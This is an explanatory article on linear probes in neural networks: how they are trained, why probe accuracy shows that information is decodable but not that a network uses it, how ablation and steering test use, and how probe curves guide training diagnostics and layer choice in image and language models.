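# Linear probes for choosing layers and guiding training, and why they do not explain what features mean

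## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare the accuracies to find where in the network the property is easiest to predict. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors. Within a few years, researchers had also applied it to translation systems, sentence vectors and image classifiers.

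A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are called its activations. They form a vector, h, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries (4,096 for each word or word fragment in the language model Llama-2-7B). To probe a network, an investigator runs inputs through it while it is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, and works on copies of the activations.

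### The probe and its training

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. For a layer with activations h, the probe is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b holds one number per class. Wh + b gives every class a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over examples of −log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class. The loss on a single example is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

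Training uses gradients, which specify how to change each weight to lower the loss. In probing, gradients update only the probe's parameters, W and b, and leave the network fixed. If they also updated the network, it would change in ways that lower the probe's loss, and the accuracy would describe the altered network rather than the original. For a numerical target, such as a person's year of birth, the probe is a linear regression trained with squared error instead of a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy.

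The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a label and gather inputs for which the label is known. It need not be the label the network learned to predict. In Belinkov's example the network judges the sentiment of a text and the probe predicts parts of speech.
2. Run every input through the frozen network and store the activations of one layer.
3. Split the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
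4. Fit W and b on the training set, and use the validation set to settle choices such as when to stop.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set, which played no part in the fitting.
6. Repeat with a fresh probe for each of the other layers.

A probe curve plots probe accuracy against layer depth. Alain and Bengio drew these curves for image classifiers, in some cases at several points during training.

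The held-out test matters because a probe can have enough weights to fit even arbitrary labels on its training set. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million numbers per image, and Alain and Bengio found that a single probe on one of these layers could take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. They therefore reduced the probe's input, either by keeping a fixed random subset of the activations or by pooling each channel over all positions in the image.

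### Linear separability

Two classes are linearly separable when a flat boundary can separate all the points of one class from all the points of the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. With two classes, the probe's boundary is the set of points where w·h + b = 0, where w is the difference between the two rows of W and b is the difference between their offsets. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and people call it the probe's direction. Test accuracy measures how well a flat boundary fitted to the training examples separates new ones.

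A layer's activations can contain information that a linear probe cannot recover. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and the label is "yes" when their signs agree and "no" when they differ. The two numbers determine the label, but the "yes" points fill two opposite quadrants, so no straight line separates them from the "no" points. If all four quadrants are equally common and the points are spread evenly over them, a linear probe does no better than chance. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer could predict the label.

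Probe accuracy tends to rise with depth in trained image classifiers, even though, by the data processing inequality, a layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw contents of an image file, written as hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone facing the lion. Probe accuracy rises because successive layers discard some information and rearrange the rest into a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

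Fitting the probe is a convex problem, which means that any local minimum of the loss, as a function of W and b, is also the lowest value the loss can reach. Two people who fit the same kind of probe to the same activations and labels should therefore reach the same loss wherever they start, and a difference between two layers cannot come from one fit getting stuck in a poor local minimum. However, if the probe can separate the training examples perfectly, scaling up W keeps lowering the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. In practice people stop training early or add a penalty on large weights (regularisation). Either choice can change the probe's direction while hardly changing its accuracy.

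### Pictures of activations

Papers in this literature use the word "visualisation" for several different things. Of these, only a plot of the probe curve reports a test against labels. The curve's shape depends on the label as much as on the network. Across the same layers, probe accuracy can rise for object class and fall for position in the image.

A scatter plot reduces each activation vector to two coordinates and draws it as a dot. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and keeping the first two. t-SNE and UMAP, two other common methods, instead arrange the dots so that near neighbours in the full space stay close on the page. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) value such plots as a source of hypotheses that then need a proper test.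 Testing is especially important for separability, because a direction with little variance may divide two classes cleanly, and PCA will drop it. t-SNE can also make weakly separated clusters look distinct. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that for any clustered dataset there is another, with clusters as weakly separated as one likes, that yields exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is possible because adding the same constant to every squared distance between points does not change t-SNE's result, even when the constant is large enough to make all the points almost equally far apart.

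Vision transformers, a common type of image model, cut an image into small squares called patches and compute a vector of features for each. These patch features can be shown as a colour map in the shape of the original image by using PCA to reduce each patch's vector to three numbers, which set its red, green and blue values. The colours are arbitrary. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced Meta's vision model of that name, tried all eight ways to choose the signs of the three components with all six ways to assign them to colours, and printed the most compelling map. Such a map shows which patches resemble each other, but only within one image if PCA runs separately on each image, as in *ReCoCo* (2026), a paper on training vision models.

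A similarity map is simpler and shows the cosine similarity between one chosen patch's features and those of every patch. The similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. If the chosen patch is on a dog, a good map shows high similarity across the dog and low similarity on the grass. Neither kind of map uses labels or a probe.

The last kind of picture shows the images that most activate a single unit (one entry in the activation vector) or a single direction. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two ways to get these images. One is to search a large dataset, which takes a lot of computation and may miss informative images. The other is to generate an image by optimisation, which may produce a "fooling" pattern that activates the unit without looking like anything natural. Whole images can also be too coarse. In *Interpreting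 vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), many early-layer features responded in only a few patches, sometimes one, so the researchers displayed the top patches instead. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### Decodable, used, and what a feature means

Information is decodable from a layer if a probe can recover it from the activations. The network uses the information if removing or changing it in the activations changes the output accordingly. The meaning of a feature, whether a unit or a direction, is the property of the input it tracks across all the inputs it responds to, not only those in one labelled set.

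Two surveys from 2026 distinguish decodability from use in much the same way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) examine the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. They find that the literature often conflates how a representation forms, from input to activations, with how the network uses it, from activations to output. They propose defining the two separately. A feature is linearly represented if some weights W and bias b predict it from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network uses that representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output. Both claims hold only for a specified model, location in the model, feature and input distribution.

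On this account, even high probe accuracy cannot show whether a model uses a property, because the probe is trained only on activations and labels, which do not depend on later layers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. They accept probes for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information and suggesting hypotheses. They do not accept probes as evidence that a model relies on a property, or low accuracy as evidence that information is absent. The example of the agreeing signs shows that inferring absence from low accuracy is unsafe.

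It is also hard to tell what a probe's direction means, because the investigator supplies the label. Belinkov observed that investigators must choose a property before probing, so they tend to test only what they already thought to look for. Fitting a probe finds a best direction for any set of labels, and that direction is then named after the label, even if it tracks something else. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns may get part of its accuracy from how common the words are. Separating the two effects requires words whose frequency suggests the wrong part of speech.

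Evidence that a network uses information comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations during a run, made to see how the output responds. Ablation removes a direction, unit or feature from the activations. To remove a direction w, it replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. To remove a set of SAE features, it subtracts each feature's direction times its current strength, as in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h + αv, to push behaviour one way. A common choice for v is the mean difference, the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other. Both kinds of result need interpretation, because the output may stay the same after an ablation if the network holds a second copy of the information, and a steering vector may work by disturbing several features at once.

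### An example with two numbers

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, h1 and h2, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each number is y plus independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 1 for h1 and 0.1 for h2. The rest of the network outputs the sign of h1 and ignores h2.

By the formula for the bell curve, the log-odds that y is +1 are 2h1/1² + 2h2/0.1², or 2h1 + 200h2, so the best linear probe gives h2 100 times the weight of h1. The probe's average score for either class is about ten standard deviations from the boundary, so it practically never errs. The network relies on h1, which is on average only one standard deviation from the boundary, so it is right 84% of the time.

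Now set one of the numbers to zero and leave the probe's weights as they were:

| Activations | Network is right | Fixed probe is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84% | almost 100% |
| h2 set to zero | 84% | 84% |
| h1 set to zero | 50% | almost 100% |

Ablating h2 removes nearly everything the probe relied on but doesn't change any of the network's outputs. Ablating h1 makes the network give the same answer to every input but barely lowers the probe's accuracy. The network therefore uses the noisy copy of y in h1, while the probe's accuracy comes almost entirely from the clean copy in h2.

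Steering gives the same result. The mean activation for y = +1 minus the mean for y = −1 is the vector (2, 2). Adding it to the activations of inputs with y = −1 raises the share of those inputs for which the network outputs +1 from 16% to 84%. Adding a vector of the same length in the probe's direction changes almost nothing but h2, and raises that share by less than one percentage point.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows beforehand which of them behave like h2. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a similar case in a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B. Regression probes without regularisation put most of their weight on directions along which the activations barely vary, and interventions along the probes' directions hardly changed the output. Whereas h2 carries y accurately, much of the correlation between these low-variance directions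 and the target in Llama-2-7B was only about as large as sampling noise alone would produce.

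## Alain and Bengio's probes: watching a network train

During training, people usually watch the loss at the network's output. A falling loss means the network as a whole is improving at its task, but it doesn't show which layers are responsible. Alain and Bengio wanted to measure every layer at any moment of training, which is why they compared their probes to thermometers. Their probes predict the same label that the network is learning to predict, unlike earlier probes of word vectors. The last step of such a network is also a linear classifier, so the probe curve shows how far each layer has got in preparing the input for that step.

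### Less information, better probes

The data processing inequality, under which no layer can add information about the label, is a statement about mutual information. The mutual information I(A; Y) between a layer's activations A and the label Y is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality states that if the next layer computes its activations B from A alone, then

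I(B; Y) ≤ I(A; Y)

Anyone who has A can work out B, so having both is worth no more than having A alone. Having both is also worth at least as much as having B alone, so B cannot be worth more than A. The same argument applies to every layer in turn, back to the raw input.

Probes can still do better on later layers because mutual information assumes a reader who can carry out any computation, however long, and a linear probe cannot. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this difference into a definition. Choose a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y|A) be the lowest average of −log of the probability given to the correct label that any predictor in V can reach when it sees A, and let H_V(Y) be the same quantity when it sees nothing. The usable information is then

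I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|A)

This is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, and the inequality holds. If V is limited to linear probes, H_V(Y|A) is the lowest cross-entropy a probe can reach, and computation can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but helps any reader who cannot break the code.

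In the earlier example of whether two signs agree, a linear probe on the two numbers h1 and h2 gains 0 bits. If the next layer computes the product h1h2, which is positive exactly when the signs agree, a linear probe on the product gains the full 1 bit.

The definition of usable information does not guarantee that it rises with depth, so probe error that falls with depth is an observation about a particular network. In an untrained network, usable information can collapse. For an early version of their paper, Alain and Bengio generated 100 artificial, linearly separable datasets and passed each through 32 fully connected layers with random weights. Probe error was practically zero on the raw data and rose towards 50%, the error of random guessing, in the deepest layers.

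### Probe curves in image classifiers

The smallest network that Alain and Bengio probed had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. They put probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Before the network was trained, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe on pixels can only compute weighted sums of them, but after random filters and a ReLU it can combine many nonlinear functions of the pixels, and some combinations separate the digits better. After ten passes through the training data, error fell at every step but one, where it rose slightly.

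Random layers helped in this small convolutional network but hurt in the 32-layer one. Part of a trained network's probe curve may therefore be due to its architecture, so later studies also probe a copy with random weights.

ResNet-50 is a much larger classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. Its probe error fell from 0.99 at the input, hardly better than guessing, to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Training probes on a finished network like this one is manageable because researchers can save the activations to disk once and reuse them. Alain and Bengio's system could run about 100 images per second through the network but read stored activations at 6,000 per second.

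Following a large network through training takes far more computation, because every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) needs its own set of probes. Alain and Bengio at first gave up on this for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They had saved a checkpoint every hour for two to three weeks of training, and fitting about 20 probes to each one was impractical. The later version of the paper shows four moments spread over two weeks of training, with each probe restricted to 1,000 randomly chosen activations. At the first moment, every probe was wrong almost all the time. By the fourth, error fell smoothly from the early layers to the late ones.

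The sampling makes the layers hard to compare with one another. One probe location had about 4,000 activations, and its probe used a quarter of them. Another had 426,320, and its probe used less than a quarter of one per cent. A layer may therefore look worse only because the sample left out more of it. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that they had no fair solution, though comparisons among the 13 of 17 locations with more than 100,000 activations are less uneven. Comparing a layer with itself at two points in training is safer because the sampled share stays the same.

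Inception v3 also has an auxiliary head, a second classifier attached partway through the network, whose loss is added to the main loss during training. The probes showed this head slightly ahead of the main one in the first part of training, and Alain and Bengio took this as confirmation that the branch was "leading training". But Inception's designers had trained the network with and without the head, and found little difference for most of training (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*). The two runs looked virtually identical until both had reached high accuracy, and the network with the head pulled slightly ahead only near the end. They concluded that the head acts as a regulariser, and that such heads probably don't help the lower layers develop, which had been the original idea. The probes may have measured the early lead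 correctly, but the lead did not explain what the head was for.

The steady improvement with depth has held up better. Alain and Bengio found it surprising, because training demands linear separability only at the last layer, and they called for an explanation. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a regular pattern using a measure that needs no probe. Their "separation fuzziness" D compares the spread of activations within each class with the distances between the class averages, so a low D means well-separated classes. In networks that they trained until they fitted the training data, D after l layers was close to

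D_l = ρ^l · D_0

where D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw data and ρ is a constant below 1. Each layer thus removes about the same fraction of the remaining fuzziness. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, which halves D roughly every three and a half layers and cuts it by a factor of about 45 over 19 layers.

The law describes networks at the end of training. At the start, D may even increase with depth, and the lower layers usually improve before the upper ones. Alain and Bengio had seen the same order in very deep networks, where probe error fell first near the input and later towards the output. The law is an empirical regularity in image classifiers, measured on training data with the network's own classes as labels. For other labels or unfamiliar images, probe accuracy often peaks before the last layer.

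### A network with a dead half

A network that Alain and Bengio designed badly on purpose provided the best case for using probes as a diagnostic tool. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, far more than MNIST needs, and ordinary gradient descent could not train it. They then added a skip connection that fed the input image into layer 64 alongside the output of layer 63, and the loss fell. They expected the second half of the network to learn first, since it now received the image directly, and wanted to see whether the first half would become useful afterwards.

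Alain and Bengio probed a 128-layer network in which the image entered at the input and again at layer 64. At the start of training, probes did well near the input, got worse with each further layer, recovered at layer 64, and then got worse again. The data processing inequality allows this recovery because layer 64 does not depend on layer 63 alone. As training went on, the probes improved in the second half of the network but not in the first, even after 2,000 minibatches (the small groups of examples between weight updates). Alain and Bengio called the first half a dead segment. Its weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through it. The loss alone would not have revealed the problem, because the network appeared to be learning normally.

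The early version of their paper suggests why such a segment stays dead. If deep layers start with activations that are almost useless for the task, the gradients calculated from them are almost useless too, so the weights that produced those activations do not improve. In the network with the skip connection, the second half could lower the loss without the first.

Despite the low probe accuracy, layer 63 may have held information in a form that only the later layers could decode, though this is unlikely because those layers also received the image itself. An ablation that replaced layer 63's output with a constant would show whether the predictions depend on it, but Alain and Bengio did not report one.

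Training can still matter in layers where probe accuracy has levelled off. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that deep image classifiers often reach nearly their final probe accuracy long before the last layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, probes reached over 98% of the final accuracy by layer 7. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compress the activations, and their weights change little during training. But when the researchers reset those weights to their values before training, the network's performance deteriorated significantly. The final classifier depends on the form of the tunnel's output, even though a new classifier could identify the classes from much earlier activations. The probe curve therefore supports cutting the network at layer 7 and training a new classifier there,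 but not resetting the later layers while keeping the original classifier.

Alain and Bengio's results support using probes during training to find segments that carry no useful signal while the loss falls, and to check whether auxiliary losses are working. In the early version, they attached a classifier to every sixteenth layer of the same 128-layer design, without the skip connection, and added the classifiers' losses to the main loss. This made the previously untrainable network trainable, and the probe curves showed error falling through the whole stack.

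But they chose the regular spacing in advance and did not test whether auxiliary losses work better when placed where the probe curve is poor. They also did not remove the dead half and compare the resulting network with the original, or use probes to decide when to stop training. The paper shows that probes can find a fault, but not how much acting on that finding improves a network.

### Features that form while the loss stands still

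In the network with the dead half, the loss fell while half the layers learned nothing useful. A network can also learn useful features while its loss barely falls. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on ten problems with textbook solutions, including binary addition and multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. Each model saw every training example at most once. As the researchers increased the computing budget, the best loss for six of the tasks fell hardly at all or only gradually at first, then steeply. Similar transitions appeared within single training runs.

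The intermediate results of a known algorithm can serve as targets for probes. In arithmetic addition, one such result is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. Another is the queue of points still to visit in breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point. Naidu and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every position in the sequence and every layer, using 10,000 examples that the model had not trained on. For each position, they kept the probe with the lowest training loss and measured its loss on 1,000 new examples. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure on an otherwise identical model with random weights.

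Several of these features became decodable during the slow phase, before the steep drop in the loss. Naidu and colleagues call them quiet features. They include the carry in addition and multiplication, the queue in breadth-first search and, in the largest-sum task, whether the previous number was negative. Other features became decodable only during or after the steep drop, such as the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number. Features became decodable first at early positions in the arithmetic and largest-sum tasks, but first at late positions in breadth-first search.

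In binary addition, a model can learn part of the task without lowering its loss. Each output bit except the last depends on three bits, the two input bits in that column and the carry, and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are random, a model that knows the carry but cannot yet combine it with both input bits has only a 50% chance of guessing the output bit. Its loss stays at about 0.69 per bit (the natural logarithm of 2) until it has learned every part of the calculation. Naidu and colleagues give the same general explanation, that these tasks are all-or-nothing.

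To test whether the models used the features, they moved each activation vector x along the probe's direction until the probe's score was exactly zero:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

This is the ablation described earlier, but with the offset b included, so the probe ends up undecided between the two answers. They also ablated random directions for comparison. The test losses were as follows.

| Task (length) and ablated feature | No ablation | Feature ablated | Random direction ablated |
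|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (16 bits), carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (16 bits), next bit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (32 bits), next bit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.789 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplication (16 bits), carry | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Largest sum (64 numbers), previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |
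| Breadth-first search (11 points), queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |

In 32-bit addition, ablating the next bit of the first number raised the loss above what guessing each bit would give. In 16-bit addition, ablating the same feature had no effect, even though a probe could decode it. Ablating the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss about forty-million-fold, to 0.031, but the ratio is that large only because the loss had been so close to zero. At a loss of 0.031, the model still typically gives the correct symbol a probability of about 97%.

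The losses without ablation also show that the addition models had already mastered the task. The ablations are therefore good evidence that finished models use several of these features, but they cannot show that a model was using the carry during the slow phase, which the probes cover. Many quiet features became harder to decode again after the transition. Perhaps the models with the largest budgets had switched to other representations, but Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this. A later fall in probe accuracy therefore need not mean that the model has got worse.

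Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, intervened during training. They tracked attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others, in mostly shallow transformers learning algorithmic tasks. Attention moved towards its final pattern while the loss was still flat, and directly changing the attention altered how long the plateau lasted. This is stronger evidence that progress not visible in the loss affects later training, though it concerns attention patterns rather than features found by a probe.

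A flat loss is therefore a weak reason to abandon a run if probes show the needed parts forming. But this requires knowing which parts to look for, and they are known for few tasks besides textbook algorithms.

### When the probe curve goes flat too

Probe accuracy can also level off while a network is still developing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 early checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 training steps. The probes separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until the last checkpoint, at step 36,000.

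Part of the trouble is that the label is easy, since one loaded word reveals the answer. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs in which only mild words differ, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The probes began to separate these at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the loaded words, so a harder label keeps the probe curve informative for longer.

Another remedy is to measure how much random noise a probe's input can take before accuracy drops below 60%. Late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones on this measure, largely because their activations are about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbs them less. When Reblitz-Richardson corrected for size, the ratio fell to about two. The correction also removed most of the change in robustness that had appeared after accuracy levelled off. Comparisons within a layer were more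 reliable. After further training on three different sets of texts, peak probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in every case, but the model trained on bare moral statements ("Stealing is wrong") tolerated less noise than the other two.

Refitting the probe at every checkpoint also hides rotation. If the direction that separates two classes rotates during training, a new probe fits the new direction and its accuracy stays the same. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, therefore project the activations onto random directions that stay fixed throughout training. They found that what these projections measure and what a refitted linear probe can recover may develop differently over the same run.

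## Choosing the layer to read or plot

People often reuse a trained network for another task by freezing it and training a small model on one layer's activations, which is called feature extraction. A probe curve can help them choose the layer, because its peak marks where a linear probe best predicts one particular label. The best layer may be different for a new label, a nonlinear decoder or a plot.

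### Why the peak moves

In a supervised classifier, probe accuracy on the training label should peak at the end of the network, because a well-fitted probe on the activations just before the network's own linear classifier should roughly match that classifier's accuracy. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and adds that these activations also tend to work well for other classification tasks. The argument doesn't apply to a network trained for something other than classification.

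Their own model, ImageGPT, is the best-known early example. It has the architecture of the language model GPT-2, but they trained it on images. They shrank each image to 32 × 32 pixels, reduced its colours to 512, and laid the pixels out row by row as a sequence of 1,024 symbols. The model learned to predict each pixel from the earlier ones, without class labels. Before probing a layer, they averaged its activations over all positions.

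In the 48-layer version, probe accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a probe on the best layer reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 94% for features from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet with labels. A probe on the final layer was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than one on the best layer, so it no longer outperformed the ResNet features.

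Chen and colleagues suggest that each position first gathers information from its surroundings into a description of the whole image, and that later layers then use this description to predict the next pixel. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a plain-language account of the work, compares this to a bottleneck autoencoder, a network whose designers make the middle narrow to get useful activations there. ImageGPT's layers are all equally wide, so the useful activations in its middle layers came from training alone. The probe curve is consistent with this two-phase explanation but does not test it.

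Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a similar pattern in language models. They used each layer's activations to represent whole texts and tested these representations on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks (reranking means sorting candidate texts by relevance). The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next word, and BERT, which fills in masked words. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and was often near the middle of the model.

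Skean and colleagues also probed five image models for ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of them and peaked in the middle only in AIM, which is autoregressive, meaning it is trained to predict image patches one after another. They concluded that autoregressive training causes the peak in the middle. It may be a common cause, but it cannot be the only one, because BERT is not autoregressive and its intermediate layers also did better than its last. The image test also covered only one kind of label. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was one of the four models whose accuracy kept rising, but its best layer for other kinds of labels is well before the last.

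### Perception Encoder

A model trained to match images with text produces one vector for the whole image, which should lie close to the vector for its caption. Captions rarely describe where every edge lies or how far away each surface is, so training does little to preserve these details in the output.

*Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced Meta's family of image models of that name, measured how much this matters. The largest core model has 50 layers and about 1.9 billion parameters, and learned from 5.4 billion image–text pairs. Meta's researchers froze it, tested its layers one by one, and did the same with other models. Three of the tasks need information about each part of the image:

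- Tracking follows an object through a video by matching patch features between frames, with no training at all.
- Segmentation uses a linear probe to assign a category to each part of the image.
- Depth estimation uses a trained decoder, more powerful than a linear probe, to predict distances.

Each cell below gives the best score and the layer it came from, then the score at the last layer. AIMv2 was trained partly to write captions, and the last row is a further-tuned version of Perception Encoder.

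| Model | Tracking (higher is better) | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder core, 50 layers | 56.8 (layer 32); 42.8 | 41.5 (layer 44); 38.6 | 0.249 (layer 39); 0.309 |
| DINOv2-g, 40 layers | 58.5 (layer 40); 58.5 | 48.7 (layer 37); 48.4 | 0.279 (layer 27); 0.290 |
| AIMv2-3B, 24 layers | 54.7 (layer 13); 29.3 | 41.6 (layer 20); 31.9 | 0.311 (layer 16); 0.326 |
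| Perception Encoder spatial, 50 layers | 61.5 (layer 50); 61.5 | 49.3 (layer 49); 48.9 | 0.262 (layer 46); 0.275 |

The core model has a different best layer for each task. The choice of layer can reverse a comparison between models. At the last layer, DINOv2-g estimates depth better than the core model (0.290 against 0.309, where lower is better), but at each model's best layer, the core model does better (0.249 against 0.279).

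The researchers explain the tracking peak with attention maps. Up to layer 32, each patch draws mostly on its neighbours. From layer 33 on, a few background patches become "global tokens" that every patch draws on. Tracking compares patch features directly and has no trained part that could use the global tokens. Tasks that depend on recognising objects, or that have a larger decoder, can benefit from them and do better with later layers. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two changes that happen at neighbouring layers in one model. Removing the global tokens during a run would test it more directly.

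Judging by the last layer can also hide progress between training methods. The researchers made a series of changes to a standard recipe for text matching and tested object detection after each one. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points in total, but the last layer's score stopped improving early in the series. They suspect this is why earlier work found that text matching scales poorly to such tasks.

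They then tuned the core model to bring the good features to its output. For the spatial version, they trained the last layer to reproduce the original model's layer 41, which was near the peak for many tasks. They also trained the similarities between its patches to match those from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. After tuning, the last layer was the best for tracking and close to the best for segmentation and depth. The tuned model also beat the original model's best layers on tracking and segmentation, so the tuning did more than move existing features. For depth, however, the tuned model's output (0.275) is still worse than layer 39 of the untuned model (0.249), so that layer is the better choice for someone who needs only depth.

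The researchers attached the image model to the language model Llama and trained both. They compared three attachment layers, because the best layer of a frozen model may not be the best one to train further. Layer 47 had an average score of 78.1, compared with 76.9 for layer 41 and 75.9 for layer 50. It had also been the best frozen layer for answering questions about images, so in this case the frozen test predicted the right choice. The researchers discarded the three layers after it.

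### Depth in DINOv3

*DINOv3* tests its 40-layer, 7-billion-parameter model layer by layer. Accuracy in classification and segmentation rose smoothly to the last layer. Performance on depth estimation, tracking and 3D correspondence (finding the same point of an object in two views) peaked near layer 32. Those peaks were only slightly better than the last layer's results, and the paper recommends the last layer as a default.

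Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, seem to contradict this. They studied DINOv3-L, a 24-layer model that Meta trained to imitate the large one, and found that depth becomes ever more predictable towards the last layer. But their test differed in several ways. For each of 100 indoor photographs, they fitted a separate linear regression at every layer to predict each patch's depth from its 1,024 activations. They measured R², the share of the variation in depth that the regression explains, and they don't mention testing on held-out patches.

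This matters because the regression has nearly as many weights as data points. At 640 × 480 pixels, the size Wang and colleagues use elsewhere, an image has 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches. If the activations were pure noise, the expected R² on the fitted patches would still be

1,024 / (1,200 − 1) ≈ 0.85

Fitting each image separately also makes the task easier. If the nearest objects are chairs in one photograph and a table in another, each regression can rely on whatever distinguishes those objects. The linear probe in *DINOv3* used the same weights for every image, and its score came from images outside its training set. That score is therefore better evidence of how well a layer's depth information carries over to new images.

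Model size may also explain part of the difference. *Perception Encoder* found that depth estimation with DINOv2 worked best at layer 23 of 24 in the large model but at layer 27 of 40 in the giant one. The two DINOv3 results may therefore both be right for the models tested.

Wang and colleagues also trained full depth estimators on driving scenes. Giving the decoder four copies of the last layer instead of four evenly spaced layers lowered the error from 1.794 to 1.743 metres, and mixing in selected intermediate layers lowered it to 1.721. The image model's weights also changed during the first 20 of the 30 rounds of training, so the result is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune DINOv3-L but is weak evidence about which frozen layer is best.

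For industrial inspection, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (*Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, 2025) built a defect detector on a 12-layer DINOv3 model, using one defect-free example per product type. Layer 10 worked best overall, layers 9 and 11 did about as well, and layers 6 and 12 did worse. They compared the layers on a benchmark they also used for their main results, so layer 10's advantage may look somewhat larger than it is.

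The evidence suggests that each label has its own best layer, though this is often a range of neighbouring layers. The clearest case is the large DINOv3 model, where classification, segmentation and depth were all tested with linear probes on the same network. *Perception Encoder* changes the decoder along with the label, so either could change which layer scores best. Using the last layer instead of the best one lowers scores only slightly in DINOv3, but it cuts AIMv2's tracking score almost in half.

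### Why the best layer may make a poor plot

Because PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, a PCA plot can miss a separation that a probe finds easily. Suppose a layer holds three numbers. The first averages −0.5 for one class and +0.5 for the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The other two have a variance of 25 each and nothing to do with the class. If the classes are equally common, the variance of the first number is

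0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26

The top two principal components are therefore the second and third numbers. They account for 99.5% of the variance, and a plot of them shows a single round cloud with the two classes completely mixed. But a linear probe with its boundary at zero on the first number misclassifies only about three examples in ten million, because each class average is five standard deviations from that boundary.

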